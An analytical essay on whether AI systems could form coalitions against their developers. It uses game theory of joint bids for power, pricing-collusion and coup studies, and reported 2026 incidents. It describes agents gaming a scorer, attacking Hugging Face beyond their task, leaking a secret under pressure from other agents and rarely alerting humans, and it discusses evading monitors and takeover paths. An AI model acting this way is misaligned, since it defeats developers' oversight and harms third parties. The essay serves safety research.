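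The fines may also have been less effective than they appear. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by how far firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market was, and the enforcing program monitored the same two measures. An agent that learned to avoid the monitored pattern would score well even if it had found another way to keep prices up. Total profits fell by only 16 per cent, and some of that drop may have been the fines themselves. This does not prove that the firms kept colluding in another way, but a measure the program did not monitor would have been a better test. The researchers warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

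### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities can also turn the members of a human cartel against each other. Under a leniency programme, the first member to report the cartel escapes some or all of the punishment.

Suppose that each of four firms expects to gain $3 million by staying in a cartel and would pay a $10 million fine if caught. If the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of finding the cartel unaided, the expected fine is $1 million and each firm stays. Now let the first firm to confess go free, giving up the cartel's profit but avoiding the fine. If a silent firm faces a chance $q$ that at least one of the other three confesses, its expected fine rises to $10 × (0.1 + 0.9$q$) million, and staying in is worth 2 − 9$q$ million. Confessing is better once $q$ passes about 22 per cent, which happens if each of the other firms has a chance of confessing of just over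 8 per cent. Leniency can therefore break up a cartel that the fine alone would not, even when each firm thinks any one of the others is unlikely to confess.

Leniency depends on the members of a human cartel knowing that they made a deal, so that they can confess to it. A Q-learning program has no deal to report. Language models can write a report, but their notes in Lee's experiments showed that it might not be accurate.

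A survey by Idowu and colleagues, cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, lists leniency and whistleblowing among the measures against human cartels that people might adapt for AI agents. It also lists obstacles, including the difficulty of attributing a joint outcome to particular agents and the fluid identity of the agents. A firm that confesses in exchange for immunity still exists the next year to benefit from it. It is less clear what developers could promise an AI system that they may soon copy, retrain or replace, or whether the system would believe the promise.

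Leniency for members that report may work better against a deliberate coalition than against accidental high prices. AI systems planning to take power together would need some understanding of what they were doing, so a member would have a plan to report.

### Developers as opponents

Developers have much stronger tools than anyone in these experiments. They can retrain an AI system, switch it off, cut its contact with other systems or change what it sees. Much weaker measures reduced collusion in the pricing experiments, and some nearly removed it. Keppo and colleagues weakened it just by hiding a rival's past prices from one seller, and developers could withhold far more. Pricing collusion in a market of passive buyers therefore probably overstates how well a coalition would hold up against people trying to break it.

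It is hard to tell how exaggerated, because the opponents in these studies faced little resistance. The Q-learning programs could not anticipate a change in the rules, and Garra's models did not detect the regulator. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told their agents what the monitoring program tracked, but the agents could not switch it off, mislead it about how much they had produced or outlast it. Collina and colleagues come closest to modelling an intelligent response. When they let the other agents adapt to one agent leaving the collusion, the high price could survive.

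More capable systems might plan around a countermeasure in ways that no pricing agent has had the chance to try. They could stay just below a monitor's threshold, or behave well only while they expected to be checked. Retraining a system every time a monitor catches it could also produce a system that the monitor no longer catches. And where developers use AI systems as monitors, a coalition might include the monitor, whereas Garra's sellers could not recruit the regulator.

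The enforcing program of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acted in 81 of its 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. It mostly corrected firms that had already begun to collude, which was possible because each offence was small and there was always another round. Developers can use the same approach against bad habits that build up between systems over months of ordinary work, such as a checker letting another system's errors through. It would be of little use against a successful joint bid for control, because developers could no longer impose the penalty.

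## The theory of a joint bid for power

Developers could probably punish a bid for power only if it failed, so a system deciding whether to take part would mainly consider the chance of failure. Its choice would depend on its confidence in the other participants, whereas a colluding seller's choice depends on how much it values future profits.

### When joining pays

Suppose that several AI systems each decide once, without seeing the others' choices, whether to join an attempt to take control. A system that joins gains $G$, measured by its own goals, if enough others join too. If too few do, its developers retrain it or switch it off, and it loses $L$. Staying out is worth 0. A system that puts the chance of success at $p$ should join only if $pG$ exceeds $(1-p)L$, which means

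$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Let $G$ be 10 and $L$ be 50, and suppose the bid needs ten systems, so each depends on nine others. Joining has a positive expected value only if the chance that all nine join is above the threshold of 50/60, or 0.83. If each of the nine is 95 per cent likely to join, independently of the rest, that chance is $0.95^9$, or 0.63, and joining brings an expected loss of about 12. If each is 99 per cent likely to join, the chance is 0.91 and joining brings an expected gain of nearly 5. Joining breaks even when each is about 98 per cent likely to join.

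All ten systems would do better if all ten joined, but that isn't enough to make them join. A system that thinks its partners are 95 per cent likely to join should stay out. Its partners can make the same calculation, so 95 per cent was too high. If all ten are sure of one another, joining is the best choice for each, and their confidence turns out to be justified. Everyone joining and everyone staying out are both equilibria, and the formula doesn't show which to expect.

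The developers could offer a reward worth 5 to any system that informs on the plan, much as leniency programmes reward the first member of a cartel to confess. Joining would then have to be worth more than 5 instead of more than 0, so the threshold would rise to 55/60, or 0.92. The bid would no longer go ahead with partners who are each 99 per cent likely to join. The margin is tiny, because the bid would go ahead at 99.1 per cent, but the reward would probably also make the partners less reliable. A reward of 10 would remove any gain from joining even a bid that was certain to succeed, provided the systems believed they would receive it.

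The required confidence is so high partly because this bid fails unless every system joins. The table compares it with a bid that has three more systems, where each system still needs only nine of the others to join.

| Chance that each other system joins | Nine others, all needed | Twelve others, any nine enough |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 0.998 |
| 99% | 0.91 | over 0.999 |

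With three systems to spare, partners who are 90 per cent likely to join are more than reliable enough. But spare systems compensate only for those that refuse and keep quiet. If each of the twelve has a 2 per cent chance of informing, the chance that none of them does is 0.78, which is below the threshold however willing they are to join. Adding members lets the group survive more refusals but also makes it more likely that someone informs.

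The result depends heavily on the choice of 10 and 50. A system that wanted control of vast resources might put $G$ at 1,000, which would lower the threshold to under 0.05, and a reward of 5 would hardly change that. $L$ might be small too, because a system that expects its developers to replace it next year loses little if they catch it. A system whose goals are satisfied by the work it already does would gain almost nothing from taking over and could lose a great deal. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI system, so the example can show which facts would make a joint bid unlikely, but not that one is unlikely.

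### Copies that decide alike

Multiplying the chances together assumes that the systems choose independently. If all ten are copies of one model and always reach the same decision, a copy that is inclined to join has good evidence that the other nine are too. From its point of view, the chance of success is then close to 1.

This matters even if the copies aren't perfectly alike. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the other nine all make the same choice as the first system, and that otherwise each joins independently with 95 per cent probability. If the first system joins, the chance that all nine others do too is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.63, or 0.85. This passes the original threshold, which independent partners at 95 per cent missed by a wide margin.

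If copies of a model make the same decisions, they also refuse the same plans, so developers who discover that one copy would report a plan have evidence that the others would too. It is uncertain how similar their decisions would be in practice, because the copies share their training but receive different instructions and information. A copy that has just read a warning about monitoring may choose differently from one that hasn't.

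### No temptation, but nothing to enforce the deal

A seller that undercuts its colluding rivals gains immediately. But if a joint bid for power needs all ten members and the other nine are sure to take part, a system that leaves gets nothing instead of gaining 10. It has no reason to leave, so its partners don't need to threaten it.

This weakens the unravelling argument against one-time coalitions, because that argument works only if somebody gains by cheating in the last round. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter stays if he trusts the others to stay, and otherwise leaves to catch a hare.

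Sellers can retaliate against a rival that takes more than its share of the market by cutting their own prices later. But a partner cheated after a successful bid may have no means left to retaliate, so it cannot rely on receiving the promised gain of 10.

Human plotters have often broken promises of this kind. In July 1968, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in Iraq with two other officers, who became his ministers of defence and the interior. Within a few years he had forced both out, and an assassin had killed the former defence minister in Kuwait. Goldring and Matthews (2023) use this case to introduce *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, a study of 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power through coups. Among members with access to armed forces or security services, the new dictators were significantly more likely to purge those who had played a key part in the coup than those who had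 not. Goldring and Matthews argue that someone who has helped overthrow one ruler has shown a willingness to overthrow the next.

If betrayal by its partners would be as bad for a system as a failed bid, the system needs at least a 0.83 chance that the bid will succeed and that the system will keep its share. Even if success is certain, the system should stay out if it thinks the chance of betrayal is above one in six. If the bid needs nine partners who are each 99 per cent likely to join, the highest acceptable chance of betrayal falls to just under 9 per cent.

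This obstacle is serious, but people still attempt coups despite it. Dictators also purged civilians more often than they purged members backed by armed forces, which Goldring and Matthews attribute to the dictators' need for help against outside threats. An AI system that its partners still needed, for example to keep the electricity running, would have similar protection.

### How small doubts stop a bid

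In the ten-system example, every system knew exactly how many others the bid needed. Real participants would have to estimate that number from what they saw of the developers' defences, and their estimates would differ slightly. Economists use global games to study such group decisions. Carlsson and van Damme set out the method in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), and Morris and Shin applied it to currency attacks in 1998.

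In a large population of AI systems, let $k$ be the share that must join a bid for power for it to succeed. Stronger defences mean a higher $k$. If everyone knows $k$ exactly, and knows that everyone else knows it, then the bid can either succeed or fail for any $k$ between 0 and 1. Even a bid that needs 90 per cent of the systems succeeds if they all expect it to.

If each system has its own slightly inaccurate reading of $k$, a system that reads 90 per cent has to consider that others may read 95 per cent. Those others have to consider that some systems may read more than 100 per cent, think the bid is hopeless and never join. Systems that read just under 100 per cent won't join either, because they expect too many others to stay out. The same reasoning applies to lower and lower readings, until the defences look so weak that joining is worthwhile despite the doubt about who else will join.

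To find where it stops, consider a system whose reading falls exactly on the dividing line. Systems with lower readings join and those with higher readings stay out. This system can't tell whether its own reading is high or low compared with the others. If it has no other information about the defences, the share of systems that join is equally likely, from its point of view, to be anything from none to all of them. The chance that the share exceeds $k$ is then $1-k$. On the dividing line that chance must equal the threshold for joining, so

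$$1-k=\frac{L}{G+L},\qquad\text{or}\qquad k=\frac{G}{G+L}$$

With gains of 10 and losses of 50, $k$ is one sixth. The systems attempt a takeover only if about a sixth of them would be enough to carry it out, even though they could all gain from one that needed nearly all of them. A reward of 5 for informing lowers $k$ to one twelfth. If $G$ is 1,000, though, $k$ is 95 per cent, and the doubt gives the developers hardly any protection.

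The result depends on each system's error being private. If the systems all make the same error, as copies might, or if they all have the same accurate public information about the defences, both outcomes are possible again.

Steps developers took to protect themselves would also affect what the systems believe. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, models a policymaker who can make an attack less appealing before anyone decides whether to attack. When the attackers' private information is relatively imprecise, having this option helps a policymaker in a strong position and harms one in a weak position. A plausible reason is that the attackers ask why the policymaker thought the move was necessary. Developers who suddenly offered large rewards for informing might likewise show their systems how worried they were.

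### What coups show about shared expectations

Military coups are probably the closest well-studied human counterpart to a joint bid for power. Singh's *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) describes the book as considering coups as battles, elections and coordination games, and focusing mainly on the last. On that view, officers choose a side mainly by judging which side the others will choose.

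Plotters therefore try to make their success look inevitable by taking over a television or radio station and announcing that they have won, usually before they have. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that officers must believe both that the coup will succeed and that everyone else believes it will. A broadcast can achieve this because each listener knows that the others have heard it, whereas an officer who reads a tweet doesn't know how many other officers have seen it. In a global game, this amounts to replacing many private readings with a single public one.

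The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey went wrong at this step. Singh explained in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, and that a general who showed his face would have convinced more people that he expected to win. They also failed to shut down CNN Türk in time, and President Erdoğan used it to address the country. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

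Singh found a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to project control. Part of this correlation may arise because plotters who are strong enough to win are also more likely to be able to seize a television station. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often than others, according to a review of Singh's book in War on the Rocks, which attributes this to the generals' connections and influence. This fits the idea of coordination, although senior generals also have other advantages.

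In a coup, a small core moves first, and the others decide once they have seen how it is going. A few AI systems could try the same thing, so that ten systems wouldn't have to commit blindly at the same moment. But when the first few announced their move to the others, the announcement would probably reach the developers too, who could respond with a show of control of their own or shut down the systems that hadn't yet moved.

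*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) proposes that about half of all coups succeed because plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore reflects the risk plotters will accept rather than the strength of the governments they attack. In the formula for the joint bid, accepting even odds means treating the gain from success as equal to the loss from failure. That is a surprising valuation for people who risk execution, unless staying out is dangerous too.

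In Capozza's model it is, because the winners purge the losing side and officers who would have preferred to wait hurry to join instead. The same threat could work on AI systems. Let $K$ be what a system loses if it stays out of a bid that succeeds. In a large group, where one system's choice hardly affects the outcome, the threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{L}{G+K+L}$$

With $K$ at 50, it drops from 0.83 to 0.45. The threat helps plotters only up to a point, because a group that frightens potential partners too much isn't worth joining. Capozza also argues that influence in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to power, so extra people add nothing. Likewise, a few AI systems in charge of a company's security might matter more than thousands that answer customers' questions.

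A government that survives a coup attempt may be safer afterwards. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others join. Once the regime has survived an attempt, they all know it is fairly strong. They may then never try again, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to hold back. Later AI systems that learned of a failed bid might also expect each other to hold back. But developers change their systems and defences so often that an old failure might be a poor guide to the next attempt.

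Anderson warns that game theory must account for the society where a coup happens, because a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one where a coup breaks with everything people regard as legitimate. Singh's main example is Ghana, which had ten successful or attempted coups between 1967 and 1981, so its officers had seen how their colleagues behaved in one. AI systems would have no comparable experience of one another, which is a reason to expect them to coordinate less well than officers do.

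### Drexler's conditions

Drexler bases his case that developers can prevent collusion on six pairs of opposing conditions, set out in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Most of them have a counterpart in the joint-bid game.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | What it changes in a joint bid |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | How many others each system must rely on |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless complete | Whether the group has members to spare |
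| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Whether the systems decide alike |
| Free communication | Few channels | How sure each system can be of the others |
| Repeated choices that others can see | One choice, hard to observe | Whether partners can punish cheating |
| Everyone knows these facts | Knowledge is not shared | Whether doubts about others' beliefs spread |

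Drexler argues that sensible engineering produces the disruptive conditions anyway. Developers who want reliable answers will have several systems propose solutions and varied critics look for faults, and any one critic might expose a deception. To get stable results, they will run a fixed model on one problem after another with no memory of the earlier ones, so it makes each decision separately. They will train each system on the information its task requires, often leaving out the wider circumstances.

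The pricing experiments mostly had the conditions in the left-hand column. A few sellers with the same goal set prices repeatedly and usually saw one another's. Drexler's account predicts collusion under those conditions, so finding it is not evidence against him.

His condition limiting systems to a single decision looks weaker when applied to a joint bid. It removes the threat of punishment that deters sellers from undercutting, but partners with nothing to gain by leaving don't need that threat. A single decision would still make it harder for the systems to build confidence in one another beforehand.

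Drexler's argument also concerns question-answering systems whose inputs developers control. Companies may prefer agents that remember past work and communicate freely, because such agents are more useful. Drexler gives good reasons to think a safe arrangement is available, but it protects people only if companies use it.

### Whether more capable systems would find a way

A common reply to Drexler is that systems much more intelligent than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it. Each could imagine the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how willing they are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough. People couldn't take part, because they can't predict the systems well enough and the systems can't verify what people would do.

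The joint-bid game shows a gap in this reply. All ten systems in the example would do better by cooperating, but even if each thinks every partner is 95 per cent likely to join, all ten should stay out. Greater intelligence would have to raise each estimate above 98 per cent to change that. It might well do so, since better reasoners are generally better at prediction. But in a global game, even very accurate readings leave systems in doubt about one another, and a system that reasons well will take the others' doubts into account.

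Defenders of Drexler's approach object that ruling out a promising AI safety method requires something close to a proof, and that the systems' intelligence does not provide one. Critics accept that no proof exists, because some conceivable groups of superintelligent systems would betray each other, but they doubt that anyone knows how to train such a group on purpose. They also suspect that systems weak enough to keep apart would be too weak to protect anyone from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Defenders answer that limited systems could still design defences and test them against simulated attacks.

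Who should bear the burden of proof depends on how heavily a developer intends to rely on rivalry between AI systems. Without proof either way, making that rivalry the only safeguard would be reckless. It would still be useful as one safeguard among several, because every extra doubt lowers a system's estimate of its chance of success.

The systems' goals might also conflict so sharply that they had no reason to cooperate, but that takes more than each wanting control of everything when only one can have it. If the developers would otherwise shut both systems down, a joint bid that gives each an even chance of ending up in control is better for each than being shut down, unless it minds the other's victory about as much as it values its own.

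By the same reasoning, one of the two systems could instead side with people against the other, and it might prefer to if people could make it a credible offer. Whether people could make such an offer is disputed, partly because of how negotiations between unequal parties tend to go.

### Faster bargaining among the strong

Powerful groups that distrust each other have often cooperated at the expense of a weaker one. For example, colonial powers that had long fought each other divided up territory whose inhabitants had no say. One explanation is that the strong communicate more often and more precisely with one another than with the weak, so they can exchange counter-offers and settle their differences before the weaker side hears about it.

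Highly capable AI systems might exchange thousands of proposals while a person was reading one, and might hide them in messages that look like ordinary work. This could make it hard for people to play the systems off against each other. A small community would face a similar problem if it offered its help to one of two rival empires that talk every week through their ambassadors, while the community gets an audience once a month. Between audiences, the first empire could hint at the offer to win a concession from the second, and the second could learn of the scheme and propose something better. The community's offer would then be out of date by the next audience.

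The comparison gives a plausible reason to expect that people would bargain badly against such systems, but it leaves out a difference in who holds power at the start. The community had no control over the empires' ambassadors or their messages, whereas developers can decide which AI systems may communicate and can retrain the ones they distrust. Fast bargaining between systems matters most when they already have a channel that developers can't monitor or independent control of resources.

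Spanish conquerors in the Americas fought one another during the conquest and still defeated the native peoples. Sufficiently powerful AI systems might likewise displace people without forming a coalition, and obstacles to cooperation between them would then offer little protection.

### Reading each other's code

AI systems are software, so they may be able to make commitments in ways that people can't. Suppose two programs can read each other's code before each makes a single choice, and both follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise don't". Both will cooperate. Neither can cheat, because a program with a different rule would have different code, and the other program would then not cooperate. Two sellers running such programs could keep the monopoly price even in a market that lasted one round, where a seller would normally profit by undercutting.

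Commitments of this kind could also solve the problem of dividing the gains. The partners might agree to build a successor system whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own, then hand it everything they control. No partner could take more than its share afterwards, because none would still be in charge.

Both schemes require the systems to understand what they are inspecting. The identity rule only requires comparing two files, so it could work for exact copies if they also knew what instructions each had received. Inspection is much harder between systems from different makers. A present-day AI model is a huge array of numbers, and learning another system's intentions from those numbers would be like two people trying to build trust by studying each other's brain scans. A system could run a copy of its partner and watch how it behaves, but the copy might suspect a test and change its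 behavior, a problem developers also face. The successor scheme also requires the partners to check that a new system really has the goals they agreed on, which developers can't yet do reliably for their own systems.

Very capable systems might also be able to cooperate without inspecting one another. They might converge on the same methods of reasoning, because some methods work better than others. Each could then predict the others' choices by working out what it would decide in their place. In a stag hunt, accurate predictions are enough, because joining is the best choice for a system that expects the others to join. If a system could do better by cheating, it would also have to treat its own choice as a reason to expect the same from the others, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational.

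Convergence may be less helpful than it sounds, however. Two systems that reason the same way would agree on how to calculate the threshold, but they might have different values for $G$ and $L$ and different evidence about the defences. They might also converge on caution, since everyone staying out is also an equilibrium.

### Systems with different owners

It is unclear why AI systems that belong to different companies would be able to inspect each other's internals. Each company has good reason to examine its own systems with its best tools, and very little reason to give a competitor's systems access to them. A system's owner should therefore usually understand it better than a potential AI partner at another company could.

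The methods AI systems would use to establish trust could also help people oversee those systems. A tool that reveals one system's intentions to another could also reveal them to the first system's developers. If systems can recruit one another by message, a developer can pose as an AI system and ask about the plan. In the ten-system example, a 3 per cent chance that each partner is a decoy reduces the chance of success to 0.76, even if every genuine partner is certain to join. How hard it is for AI systems to trust each other is therefore linked to how hard it is for people to check them, so it would be a mistake to assume that the systems will solve the first problem while people make no progress on the second.

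This is a good reason to doubt that a coalition would form easily across companies, but it assumes that owners inspect their systems carefully and that their tools keep up with those systems. A company racing to release a product may not look, and a system much more capable than the tools used on it could mislead them. It is also a much weaker reason for doubt about copies of one model inside one company, which could be similar enough to predict one another without any special access.

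The arguments for and against cooperation through shared code or similar reasoning do not rely on pricing results, and would be just as strong if every pricing algorithm began to compete. More relevant evidence would come from testing two abilities that the sellers in the pricing experiments never needed: telling a willing partner from a decoy, and predicting what another system will do when it thinks nobody is watching.

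## Reports of AI agents acting together against their developers' wishes

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large test of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on another company. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and OpenAI did not want the attack. This case is therefore much closer to a coalition against humans than one in which two programs raise the price of petrol for their owners.

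METR, a non-profit that studies what advanced AI systems can do and how they behave, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They published their findings in August 2026 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### One test, one aim

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. In each task, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data, the "flag". METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

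On the evening of 8 July, one agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model.

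The agents with impossible tasks all had the same goal, a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check whether they had also obtained the flag by permitted means, so they tried to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were looking for clues about how the scorer worked.

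The agents had organised hundreds of participants over several days to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer did not include. They could have passed just by submitting the flag. A group planning to take power would need a much more accurate picture of people's defences.

### Assignments, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder of the message board and a far larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent eventually sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Its control over them was fairly loose, although Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as a "sprawling hierarchy". The new agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that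 traced back to it. Other agents directed most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could call a HOLD to make others wait or a VETO to stop a plan, and a shared file had an owner whose permission others were supposed to get. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it without permission, so it looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the agent.

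The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking who sent it.

The table-based pricing programs needed tens of thousands of rounds to adjust to a new partner, while these agents were dividing up work with unfamiliar agents within hours because they could use language. Their partners were also unusually easy to coordinate with. METR noticed that agents often understood messages too terse to make sense on their own, perhaps because the sender was the same or a similar model working on a similar task.

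### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to accept that it would probably fail its own task. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent seems to have gone through with the experiment. METR saw a number of agents crash or end their own runs this way while giving the others useful information.

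Agents often shared discoveries that did not improve their own score, and wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their "peers". METR noticed no attempts to benefit from the others' work without contributing. In a cartel, by contrast, each seller has to be deterred from taking more than its share.

However, many of the volunteers thought they had already lost. An agent that had seen its flag by a forbidden route expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did next. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up, but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The reasoning behind a joint bid implies that a system with almost nothing to lose should join even if success is unlikely.

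An agent that expected to pass made the opposite choice. It had prepared an experiment on the scorer, but estimated that the method would help it in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and could ruin its result in perhaps more than 20 per cent. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. The agents' willingness to sacrifice for the group seems to have depended at least partly on whether they had much to lose.

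### One refusal and no reports

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One explained why it would continue anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused to take part at all because it recognised another agent's actions as malicious. A second found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but kept attacking in other ways. The group dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset after one agent vetoed it as manipulation. Ethical objections therefore had some effect, but they mostly stopped particular steps and very rarely kept an agent from joining.

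No agent alerted a human. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

This silence matters for the joint bid, because a small chance of informing can be enough to deter the participants. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so was about one in 170,000. Either the chance was far lower than 1 per cent, or the agents did not decide independently, as we would expect of copies that decide alike. Agents that see no easy way to report are a poor test of what others would do if developers gave them a reliable channel and a reward for using it.

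The agents also put little effort into hiding from people. They often wrote about getting past automatic security checks and tried to deceive the scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about avoiding detection by humans. A group trying to take power would have to think constantly about how to keep humans from noticing.

### The limits of the investigation

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those three unexamined questions are the most important ones for estimating the likelihood of a coalition against humans.

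According to one researcher, the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated one another's requests as instructions. If so, they may have been applying a habit OpenAI had taught them where OpenAI did not want it. That would be no less dangerous, but it would be weaker evidence that AI systems tend to band together on their own.

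The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and warns that they may have made the group seem better intentioned or better coordinated than it was. METR could not rule out that the reading agents had deliberately misled the investigators.

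OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. The numbers of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanation of why the agents acted as they did. For example, in a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, the analysis labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

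### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is more alarmed, speaking in a personal capacity. She thinks the July incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating cases known six months earlier, in which a single agent would typically edit a test or open a file of answers.

Cotra expects that within another six months the most advanced agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, and it might gradually gain control of the company as people handed over more of the work. The six-month estimate applies only to keeping the group running, not to the takeover. She also notes that the July agents barely tried to hide from people, and thinks they could easily have done so if that had been their aim.

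There is no agreed scale for measuring the distance to a takeover, so "more than half" is best read as showing how much the incident surprised her. The later steps also require things the July agents did not do. Their goal ended with the test. The founder of the message board passed its work to an agent that already had the same task, whereas a hidden group would have to win over newer models that might have different goals.

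However, Cotra's scenario could happen among a single developer's models, without an alliance between rival companies' systems. Many of those models are near-copies, and all of them work on shared computers. The July incident is much better evidence about that setting than about a broad coalition.

### Another message board

Other agents besides the July ones have also pooled their work without permission. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, documents roughly 18,000 posts on a little-used public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a timed research task and were allowed to read the internet but not write on it. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

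The researchers behind the site believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. They could see only the agents' posts, not their reasoning, so they can say less than METR about motives. Activity on the wiki fell sharply the day after OpenAI's staff found out about it, probably because the company intervened. METR also mentions improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Unauthorised cooperation therefore does not seem limited to one model or one badly designed test. In both OpenAI cases, however, the agents were trying to get better results on a task.

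### Help in exchange for a secret

Incidents like these cannot show how much the group changes an agent's behaviour, because nobody ran the same agents without the group. AE Studio, a software company that also researches AI safety, tried to measure this in an experiment inspired by the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* gives the main results. A coding agent had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a token, a kind of password, secret. It could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but they wanted the token before sharing it and also asked the agent to run an unknown setup script.

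| Behaviour | Forum with the group of agents | Ordinary forum |
|---|---|---|
| Gave away the token | 15% | 2% |
| Ran the script | 24% | 0% |

The figures for the group come from 181 trials and are good evidence that other agents can persuade an agent to break an explicit instruction. It is less certain how much of the difference came from the number of agents, because the ordinary forum may not have made equally tempting offers.

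The nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, according to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in all 50 of its trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gave away most of the secrets. TechRadar connects this difference with price, because the models that leaked most were cheaper. But the models also came from different developers, who train them differently, and nine models are too few to tell whether price or training explains the results.

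Some agents were told that this was their last attempt and that a different agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34 per cent ran the script, compared with 19 per cent of the others. The threatened agents faced replacement for failing the task, not for breaking the rules, so an agent that was about to fail had less reason to obey the rules.

The agents rarely volunteered what they had done but usually admitted it when asked, so a conspiracy among such agents would not last long. In a larger set of trials, 43 agents gave away the token. Eight told their users without prompting, and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of 117 agents that ran the script, 15 volunteered that they had done so and 109 admitted it when asked.

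These agents also traded a secret for help with the task their own user had set, and they did not adopt the group's aims. The same weakness could help someone recruit an AI system into a larger scheme, but it would help a developer posing as another AI system just as much.

### Following the majority

Agents can also settle on the same choice when none of them has anything to gain from it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree.

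Most models tended to pick whichever option was ahead. De Marzo and colleagues found that a standard model of magnetism, in which atoms tend to line up with the majority, describes this behaviour. In the basic version of such a model, the probability of choosing option A is

$$P(A)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

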